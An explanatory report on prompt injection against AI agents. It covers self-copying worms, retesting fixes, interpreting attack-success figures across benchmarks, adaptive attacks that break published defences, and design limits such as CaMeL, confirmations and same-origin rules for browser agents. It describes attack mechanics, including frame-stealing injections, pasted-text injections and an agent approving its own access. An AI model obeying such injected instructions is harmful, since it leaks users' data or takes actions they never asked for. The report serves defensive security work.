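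Researchers had built a self-copying prompt before. Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* described Morris II, an experimental worm aimed at connected AI applications. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI added self-copying to the goals it set for an attacker while preparing adversarial training for GPT-5.6. The finding shows that such injections can work on recent GPT models, but not how likely they are to appear outside a laboratory.

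OpenAI is responding by training future models against injections that try to copy themselves. It expects those models to be more resistant but hasn't published results. Training is the slowest fix, which is reasonable for an attack seen only in simulation. If criminals started using these injections, the company would need something faster. The obvious rule, blocking any outgoing message that repeats an incoming one, would also block ordinary email replies, which routinely quote the message they answer.

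Even an imperfect rule could stop an outbreak if it arrived early. Suppose, in another invented example, that an outbreak starts with one hijacked agent, and each hijacked agent sends out 20 copies of the attack that other agents read. If 10% of the copies succeed, each hijack causes an average of 20 × 0.10 = 2 more, and the tenth round of copying alone produces 1,024. If a rule cuts the success rate to 3%, each hijack causes an average of only 0.6 more, and the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 hijacks, including the first.

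Limiting the number of copies would also work. Cross recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent sends messages in bulk. If that limited each hijacked agent to five copies, the outbreak would die out even if the success rate stayed at 10%. Most users would rarely see the approval request.

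## Testing whether a fix holds

Before a company closes a report or withdraws an interim fix, it has to check that the attack no longer works. Resending the original attack is a weak check on its own, because a filter that blocks one phrase would pass the check, and an attack that works only occasionally may fail by chance. A thorough retest has five parts, and the company should run each part with the fix on and again with it off.

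### The five tests

1. Replay the original attack with the same tools and settings. The less often the attack worked before the fix, the more runs this takes.
2. Run variants that the company kept out of training. It is better still if they come from a different attacker. In the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.
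3. Let an adaptive attacker try again. It has to work against the repaired system and see how that system responds, because attacks written for the old version may fail for trivial reasons.
4. Rerun older attacks, since a new fix can undo an earlier one. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from previous testing periods on each new model.
5. Run ordinary tasks with no attack present, and count how many the agent completes.

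The invented calendar attack from earlier, in which a stranger's invitation made an assistant share a private document, might produce these results after the company retrains its classifier:

| Test | Fix off | Fix on |
|---|---|---|
| Original invitation: successes in 300 runs | 45 | 0 |
| Held-out variants: how many of 60 ever worked | 52 | 4 |
| Adaptive attacker: scenarios broken out of 50, with 100 attempts each | 47 | 29 |
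| Older attacks: how many of 400 worked | 9 | 15 |
| Ordinary tasks completed out of 1,000 | 910 | 870 |

The third row shows that an attacker who keeps trying can still break more than half of the scenarios, even though the first two rows look like a success. The company should therefore ship the classifier but keep the report open. The rise from nine to 15 older attacks could be chance, and engineers can find out by rerunning the attacks whose results changed. The 40 lost tasks are very unlikely to be chance, so somebody has to decide whether the fix is worth losing them.

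The "fix off" column shows whether the attack would have failed without the classifier. If the company has updated the model since the original report, the attack might fail in both columns. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its old safeguards had cut the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, a change small enough to be chance, so the new ones account for nearly all of the fall to 1.4%.

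Testers also need to confirm that turning a setting off actually turns it off. Gray Swan measured several Claude models with and without step-by-step reasoning, but a change in the default settings of Anthropic's interface had left reasoning on in both sets of runs. According to Anthropic, correcting the error raised the reported attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 without reasoning from 0.39% to 3.57% in tests where the model operated a computer through the screen, though other changes to the test may explain part of the difference.

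Companies publish much less about the fifth test than about the first four. Anthropic's prompt injection results for Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 show how far its safeguards cut attack success, but not how many of the users' tasks the agents finished with those safeguards on, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards reduce the agents' usefulness.

### One attempt or many

A published success rate usually describes either a single attempt or a series of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the formula given earlier for best-of-N sampling converts between the two. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

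Anthropic reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.0% of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁵). Anthropic reported 2.0%.

Rounding could account for most of that gap, because a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. It can't account for the larger gaps in other results. The table adds figures for Claude Opus 4.5 that The Decoder reported from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface from VentureBeat:

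| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too much because p varies from one scenario to the next, and once an attacker has broken the weak ones, further attempts achieve little. Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 scenarios and each with an average success rate of 0.2%:

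| Where the failures are | Within 15 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 scenarios, at 0.2% each | 3.0% | 86% |
| Four scenarios, at 5% each | 2.1% | 4% |
| One scenario, at 20% | 1.0% | 1% |

A gap between prediction and result therefore helps developers choose a fix. If the reported figure is close to the prediction, the weakness is widespread and probably needs retraining. If the figure is far below the prediction, a rule aimed at a few kinds of task might remove most of the failures. Users who rely on the agent for one of those tasks face a much higher risk than the average.

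The formula can also underestimate the attack success rate. It assumes that the tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an adaptive attacker learns from its failures. For that kind of attacker, a team has to measure the success rate at each number of attempts because it can't be calculated from the first-attempt rate.

The relevant figure depends on the attack. A criminal who sends one email to 10,000 people cares about the single-attempt rate. At 0.2%, about 20 of the recipients' agents would obey, and this average stays the same however the failures are distributed. Someone trying to get into one executive's inbox cares about the rate over many attempts, though each failed attempt gives the victim another chance to notice.

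### When nothing gets through

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attacks in each, and no attack succeeded. Anthropic ran this test with auto mode on, which uses probes to check incoming tool results for likely injections and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software.

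A clean result sets a limit on the true failure rate, but the limit isn't zero. If the true rate per scenario were p, the chance of 129 clean scenarios would be (1 − p)¹²⁹. Setting that equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

At 95% confidence, the attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of scenarios like these. After n trials with no successful attack, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which gives nearly the same answer here.

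Calculating the limit from the number of scenarios is safer than using all 1,290 attempts, which would lower it to about 0.23%. Ten attacks on one scenario share its strengths and weaknesses, so they provide much less information than one attack on each of ten scenarios. To support a claim that fewer than one scenario in a thousand is vulnerable, a company would need to test about 3,000 scenarios without a failure.

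A system that has no failures in one test can still fail in a later one. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had no failures in 129 environments in May 2026, with safeguards on and step-by-step reasoning off. Anthropic's July results for the same model, with auto mode, include one successful attack in 1,290 attempts. The safeguards may have differed, but a failure rate this low is well within the range the earlier result allowed.

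The 2.3% limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic later explained that, in a revised version of the test with 110 environments, it developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them on newer models. Someone who attacked Opus 5 and its safeguards directly might do better.

The attackers' zero success rate applies to the whole product. With auto mode off, they broke 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%. Allowing for chance, that is consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 15%. A developer who uses the same model without Anthropic's safeguards should plan around those figures.

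### Different surfaces, different results

A team has to test every place where an agent meets hostile text, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, attacks on the model failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. In a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, and 57.1% with safeguards on. Anthropic's later system cards describe 14 scenarios for the graphical test, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14, so the model without safeguards probably resisted every attack in three scenarios.

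A good result on two surfaces doesn't guarantee one on a third. Anthropic's July 2026 figures count single attempts, without safeguards and with step-by-step reasoning on:

| Model | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

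Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had similar results on the first two surfaces. In the browser, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. Models can be compared within a column because they faced the same test, but not across columns, because the attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts all differ.

A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. Turning off step-by-step reasoning in Opus 4.8 raised the attack success rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding, but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. A company should retest each product it sells with the settings its customers use.

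### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

The low coding figures depend heavily on the attacker used. They come from tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made up to 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the new ones, so it had not adapted to Opus 5, although Anthropic classes the test as adaptive.

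Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published results for both attackers on the same 40 scenarios:

| Model, with reasoning on | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
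| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four models against the first attacker but the least robust against the stronger one. The weaker test gave the wrong level of risk and the wrong ranking of the models.

Anthropic considers the new attacker far more permissive than anything it expects in the real world, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test. That is a fair objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast, but it also applies to the old attacker, which Gray Swan trained on those scenarios too. The stronger attacker shows how much the older figures depended on the old attacker's limits, and Anthropic will use it for its main coding test from now on.

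The last column also shows that an interim fix that works well around one model may add little to another. The probes cut the attacker's success rate by four-fifths against Opus 5 but by less than one-fifth against Sonnet 5. A company therefore has to repeat the on-and-off comparison whenever it changes the model. Even with the probes on, the attacker broke all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 at least once.

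### When one safeguard weakens another

The first attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in Anthropic's July card to 2.68% in the later one, and the number of scenarios it broke rose from 13 to 27. The main reason for the increase appears to be a safeguard meant for a different problem.

Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with cyberattacks. When one fires, the product can pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that is less capable of helping but easier to hijack. The July test left out this switch. In the later test, which included it, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the valid requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant for Fable 5.1.

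Anthropic attributes nearly all of Fable 5.1's poor coding result to the switch to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 369 aren't a fair sample, because the classifier had already removed everything that looked like hacking. The stronger attacker's successes also all came through Opus 4.8. In the browser test, the only attack that got past auto mode was against Fable 5, and it resulted from a switch to Opus 4.8.

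On Gray Swan's separate benchmark, the switch made almost no difference. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that used an older model and 0.07% of the others. A team that checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the switch was harmless. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

The fourth test is meant to find this kind of fault. A company that tightens a misuse classifier should rerun both its jailbreak and prompt injection tests on the complete product, even though nothing about injection seems to have changed.

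### The conflicting figures for GPT-5.6

The hardest results to reconcile concern OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against it 0.05% of the time. Anthropic reports in its Opus 5 card that attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark break GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, 400 times as often.

The tests differ in almost every respect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's updated figures for both types of injection:

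| | OpenAI, direct | OpenAI, indirect | Gray Swan's benchmark, in Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the hostile text | The user | An outsider | An outsider |
| Attacker | GPT-Red | GPT-Red | Human contestants, whose best attacks Gray Swan saved and reran |
| How successes are counted | Share of attempts | Share of attempts | At least one success within 15 attempts |
| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 20.0% |

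Most of the gap disappears when both tests are compared on a single indirect injection. OpenAI's figure rises from 0.05% to 3.77% when the injections are indirect, and Gray Swan's falls from 20.0% to 3.1% for one attempt instead of 15.

That close agreement is partly luck, because the tests rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's indirect test, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did best, at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol did best, while Anthropic reports 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna within 15 attempts. The differences are small in OpenAI's test but much larger on Gray Swan's benchmark, so choosing Luna for its score against GPT-Red could be a mistake.

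Safeguards don't explain Sol's weaker result either. Gray Swan's benchmark tested Claude models without their extra protections, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections. Any resulting bias would have favoured OpenAI.

OpenAI has since reported a worse figure for Sol than its competitor did. In September 2026, working with Gray Swan, it tested Sol on an enlarged set of 1,810 attacks and found a success rate of 27.0% within 15 attempts. The two companies broadly agree about how Sol performs on this benchmark, so readers have less reason to distrust the competitor's figure.

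Results from OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, are better evidence that the attackers really differ. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against Astra 0.21% of the time, one-eighteenth of the rate against Sol. On Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell much less, from 27.0% to 8.5%, according to OpenAI.

The number of attempts alone can't explain the difference between Astra's two results. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at most 15 times the average chance per attempt. At GPT-Red's rate, that is 15 × 0.21% ≈ 3.2%. To reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attacks must have succeeded at least 0.57% of the time on average, nearly three times as often as GPT-Red's. OpenAI also had safeguards switched on for Gray Swan's test.

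OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so the most likely explanation is that Astra has learned to resist that attacker better than unfamiliar ones. Some of the resistance clearly carries over to other attackers, since 8.5% is far better than 27.0%. But results against the attacker used in training exaggerate the improvement, even when the attacks themselves are new.

Both original figures for Sol are therefore sound, but they measure different things. The 0.05% is relevant to a developer worried that users will talk a chatbot out of its instructions, provided those users attack roughly as GPT-Red does. A company whose agent reads outside email or web pages should rely on Gray Swan's figures, because they cover the right kind of attack and come from people whose methods OpenAI didn't choose.

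Gray Swan's benchmark keeps changing. It had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks when Anthropic tested Opus 5 in July, and 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks when it tested Fable 5.1. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% on the older version and 4.8% on the newer one, where Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%. On the newer version, then, the risk fell by almost four-fifths between the two models, but comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5's old score would suggest it had only halved. A company that replaces a test should rerun the old model on the new test, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did here.

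Developers have little choice about replacing tests once their models reach nearly perfect scores. Anthropic dropped an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for this reason, and OpenAI dropped two of its own tests. One of OpenAI's covered known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had relied on that test alone for prompt injection. Models go out of date just as quickly. Fable 5.1 was no longer Anthropic's latest model by 11 November, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed its successor.

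### Pasted text and Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The system card published the same day supports this: Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports. According to the card, however, Opus 5.5 is also more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

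Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies text that users paste into the conversation as the weak point. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5 that developers may need to handle.

An employee might, for example, paste in a supplier's email and ask for a summary. If an outsider has put a hostile instruction in the email, it reaches the model inside the user's message, which the model has learned to trust, without the marker that would identify it as a tool result. The instruction hierarchy helps little here because it ranks text by where it arrives, so the model has to work out which parts of the message are the user's own words.

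A test suite can easily miss prompt injections in text that users paste. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 defined prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, and a team that builds all its tests on that definition will never test pasted text. Its results could improve on every surface it tests while users become less safe when they paste text.

A company moving to Opus 5.5 should therefore test pasted text as a separate attack surface. It could put the injections it already plants in emails and documents into the user's message, and compare the results with those for the model it is replacing. It should also include ordinary requests, because users paste in instructions that they want the model to follow, such as a colleague's list of edits.

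## What retraining cannot guarantee, and limits on what the agent can do

A retrained model can pass every test and still follow the next injected instruction, because training only changes how likely the model is to resist. Security engineers usually want a defence that works every time. A parameterised query, for example, stops SQL injection however the attacker words the input and however often they try. Cryptographers likewise define security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power, including attackers nobody has encountered yet. A model that resists 99.9% of attacks gives no such guarantee, since an attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

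*Building Browser Agents* (2025) applies this objection to agents with access to email, banking or company software. Detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any type of attack, and even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable for these agents.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The best-known evidence for the objection is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero for most of these defences, but those rates came from tests using old attacks or weak searches that were not designed for the defence.

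Each of the new attacks repeated the same loop of writing candidates, scoring them, and revising the best. The researchers ran this loop in four ways, using calculations on the model's internals, reinforcement learning, a genetic search, and more than 500 people in an online contest. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work.

| Type of defence | How it works | ASR of the adaptive attacks |
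|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Marks text by source, repeats the user's request or adds a protective prompt | Above 95% for all three |
| Training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign) | Trains the model on attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | Uses a separate classifier to flag hostile text | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
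| Secret checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Tests the text in a way the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% once the attacker knew how it worked |

Meta-SecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on *AgentDojo*'s static attacks, but the genetic search raised it to 96%. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together broke every scenario.

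The rates aren't comparable across defences because each defence was tested differently. The attackers had extensive access, including to the filters' confidence scores, and the three trained models had learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues say that only training that searches for new attacks as it runs has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against training on a fixed list of attacks than against the live training that OpenAI used for GPT-Red's defenders.

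*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a later retest on a small model, which found a smaller gap. Averaged across similar defences, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The size of the gap depends on the attacker, but in both studies static tests overstated how well the defences worked.

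### What newer models have changed

The attacks of 2025 would be much less effective today. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from Gray Swan's contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant that developers had solved prompt injection.

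The attacker consisted of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent could try 20 injections, share notes with the others and look up the best attempts so far. The injections in the 100 test scenarios had harmless goals. In one scenario, the user books a chemistry tutor, and the injection is meant to make the assistant record a blood pressure reading. Harmless goals matter because a model may recognise theft and refuse to steal data even if it can't tell whose instructions it is following.

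Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model tested. When other copies of the same model attacked it, it withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios, but all 320 attempts in only 66%. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood all 320 attempts in 10% of scenarios, and three leading open models did so in 1% each.

The attacker's ability mattered just as much. When the weaker Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it withstood 150 attempts in every scenario, so a company that tested only with those attackers would have reported a perfect score.

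These figures overstate the risk to customers, because Google switched off the defences outside the model and the goals were harmless, which made the attacks harder for the model to recognise. But they show that a persistent attacker can still get through, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone.

### The developers' reply

AI companies don't claim to guarantee protection against prompt injection. OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes guarantees "challenging", and compares the problem to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. It aims to keep increasing the resources that attacks require. Google, in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), says that layers of defence push attackers towards methods that take more resources or are easier to spot.

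This is a good argument when the attacker has to tailor an injection to each victim. Few attackers will make 320 attempts on one inbox, and the victim's agent won't send back a score after each. The argument is weaker when one injection works on many people, because the attacker can practise on their own account, run the search once and send the result to all of them.

The comparison with scams also supports the critics. A bank trains its staff to recognise fraud, but it also limits how much one employee can transfer without a second signature. David C, whom The Record quotes, wants companies to manage the remaining risk "through careful design, build, and operation". OpenAI has Atlas ask for confirmation before some actions. Both sides agree on combining training with limits on what the agent can do, and differ mainly on how much a company may entrust to an agent protected only by its training.

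### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its current task requires. OpenAI recommends that Atlas users keep the agent logged out of their accounts when the task allows, or log in only to particular sites. Logging the agent out of email prevents it from sending a resignation letter, but also from setting up an out-of-office reply. Narrower permissions preserve more of the agent's usefulness. An agent that may save drafts but not send them could write the reply and leave the user to send it, if the email service offers such a permission.

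*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites an experiment that replayed the same agent action with broad credentials and with credentials restricted to the task. Whether the action went through depended on the credentials. The paper itself studies a way around such restrictions, in which text on a page can lead a browser agent to approve a request for new access on its own. Permissions are therefore reliable only if the agent can't grant them.

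A company can also divide the abilities that make data theft possible among different agents. A thief needs an agent that can read untrusted text, see private data and send that data out, and the theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these abilities. One agent might research suppliers on the web with no access to company files, while another works on the files with no access to the web. Neither can then do a job that needs all three abilities, such as answering a customer's email from the order history.

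Partial separation may achieve little. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandboxed agent is still allowed to send email, an injection can hide stolen data in a plausible message. Separation also does not stop an agent from deleting files, because deletion requires no outbound channel.

An agent can be required to get the user's confirmation before it takes a consequential action. Gemini may ask before it deletes calendar events, and Atlas may ask before it buys something or sends an email. Ordinary software rather than the agent should display the exact recipient and content, because a hijacked agent could describe the action misleadingly. Each request takes some of the user's attention, and the protection weakens with use. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people don't reliably notice warnings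 and become less careful when they see too many.

Companies should ask users to confirm only actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab has proposed predicting which permissions a user would grant. This would reduce interruptions, but the protection would then depend on another model's predictions.

Link filtering blocks a less noticeable way to leak data. When an app displays an image from the web, it sends a request to the image's address, so an injection can use images to leak data as ShadowLeak did with links, without anyone clicking. Gemini therefore never displays images from outside addresses. This fixed rule works however persuasive the injection is, but it blocks some legitimate images. Google also removes links that its Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious, but this is weaker because an attacker can set up a new site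 that the service hasn't yet flagged.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The strictest designs deliberately make agents less general. Willison welcomed a 2025 paper on design patterns that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

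1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails, web pages or other untrusted text. It writes a short program for the task.
2. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no access to sensitive tools.
3. The software that runs the program tracks where every piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks the data against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to see it.

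If the user asks for an out-of-office reply, the program might read recent messages and draft text. It contains no step for writing to the chief executive, and the resignation email can't add one. The email could still change the wording of the draft or influence a choice the program already allows.

However, the privileged model must plan the whole task before any model has read the documents, so it can't carry out a request such as "follow the steps in this file", where the steps are in the untrusted text. In tests on multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays ten to a hundred times longer than with no defence.

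Weaker models pay a higher price. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compared several designs on 15 open models, most of them small, using a static *AgentDojo* attack:

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Benign utility | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

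CaMeL lost so many tasks largely because the small models wrote programs that didn't run, up to 68% of the time for one model. Progent has the agent's own model write the permissions, which ordinary software then enforces. On 14 of the 15 models, the permissions themselves allowed attacks, so enforcing them didn't stop those attacks.

CapLite, the researchers' own design, takes its rules from the tools' descriptions instead. It fixes the list of actions before the agent reads any results, and allows a payment or message only if the user's request states the recipient and amount exactly. A user who writes "pay whoever sent the last invoice" will have to confirm the details. CapLite does not protect the text of messages, so an injection could still put false information in an email to the right person.

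How a company builds such a system can cancel the benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent for command-line agents, and neither version clearly reduced the attack success rate. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models whose utility was measured.

Guarantees can also fail where one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three cooperating agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An injection in the applicant database was carried into the summary. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole text as a trusted request and also emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing data between agents separately from instructions, which lowered task success by another 3.2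 percentage points on average.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Some security gaps come from the product around the model. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading or changing a page on another, even when one is embedded in the other, as many advertisements are. An agent that can see and use everything on the screen may carry information between the two sites anyway.

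Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven browsers by hand in January and February 2026, using web pages they had built on two separate domains:

| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Types into pages when the user asks | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
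| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four have what an attacker needs. In the researchers' example, a page contains a frame from another site and a form that submits itself. Injected instructions direct the agent to include the frame's content when it summarises the page, then type the summary into the form. This attack worked on Atlas. So did the reverse, in which a frame steals data from the page around it, as an advertisement might steal from an open inbox.

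The researchers didn't find a working injection for the other three, but they hadn't tried to write sophisticated ones. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack, but the main finding doesn't depend on one. If an agent is allowed to cross the boundary between sites, the same-origin policy protects the user only as well as the agent resists injections. A browser that enforced the boundary for its agent would have stopped the theft even after a successful injection.

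Firefox gave its agent only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. It was the least risky and most limited browser in the study, according to the University of Washington. Edge was less consistent, because it kept frames from its agent but let the agent read every open tab without asking the user.

Retraining against injections wouldn't fix everything the study found. Comet's agent combined facts about a fictional user from pages on different sites. In the same way, a phishing page that contains no instructions could leave a false phone number for the user's bank in an agent's memory, and the agent might repeat the number weeks later.

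The products may have changed since the tests, and Google gave Gemini the ability to type into pages during the study. Microsoft, whose browser was among the more restricted, partly funded the work. But *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes similar exploits in unnamed products and also recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

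Applied strictly, that policy would stop an agent from copying a flight time from an email into a calendar on another site. Google compromises by limiting Chrome's agent to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

### Whether to retrain, redesign or do both

The choice depends on how much harm one successful attack could do and whether ordinary software can detect the harmful action without interpreting the text that caused it.

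If an injection makes an assistant include a false claim in a summary, the company has to rely on retraining, because software can't tell a false sentence from a true one. If an agent can read a frame from another site, the company should change the browser to block that access, since retraining would leave it in place for the next injection. For the resignation email, the company needs both an approval rule to stop the email from being sent and retraining for whatever the rule doesn't cover.

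The vending machine that GPT-Red attacked also needed both retraining and limits on what it could do. According to OpenAI, the machine already had a minimum price of $0.50, and GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to exactly that. A minimum based on what each item cost would have prevented most of the loss, though it would also have ruled out clearance sales. The machine could also have checked the sender's account before accepting a claim to be an administrator. The false claim still belongs in the training data, because it could work on agents that don't handle prices.

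A company can test its design separately from its model by replacing the model with a simple program that always follows injected instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did something similar when they told the agents to do whatever a page instructed. The design needs to change if the program can cause serious harm, however low the real model's ASR is. If the program can cause only minor harm, the fix can wait for the next round of training.

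Sometimes every effective rule would block too much ordinary work, so the company has to accept the remaining risk or withdraw the feature. Anthropic chose a partial withdrawal when it blocked Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks.

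## Organising the work in a company

Somebody has to decide whether to retrain the model, or redesign or withdraw a feature, and the options depend on who controls the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can retrain their own models, and so can a company that runs an open model itself, since the lighter training methods need only a few processors. A company that builds on somebody else's closed model can only change the instructions, filters and permissions around it, or switch to a different model.

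### Five jobs

Both kinds of company have much the same jobs to fill, although in a small one the same person may do several of them.

| Job | Developer that can retrain | Company building on another's model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack team | Runs the automated attacker and human tests, and keeps the catalogue of attacks | One engineer with an open tool, plus outside testers before a big launch |
| Model training | Trains the model on catalogued attacks and checks that it still does its work | Nobody; somebody compares models and reports attacks to the supplier |
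| Product security | Sets permissions, filters and confirmation rules | The same, as the main defence |
| Incident response | Rates each attack, ships the interim fix, and informs users and authorities | The same, with a named contact at the supplier |
| Release decision | An executive who can stop a launch and doesn't run the product | A director who doesn't run the product |

The attack team should store its held-out attacks where the trainers can't read them, or the trainers may train on them. Managers should judge the team by how many techniques it finds, not by how many of its attacks succeed.

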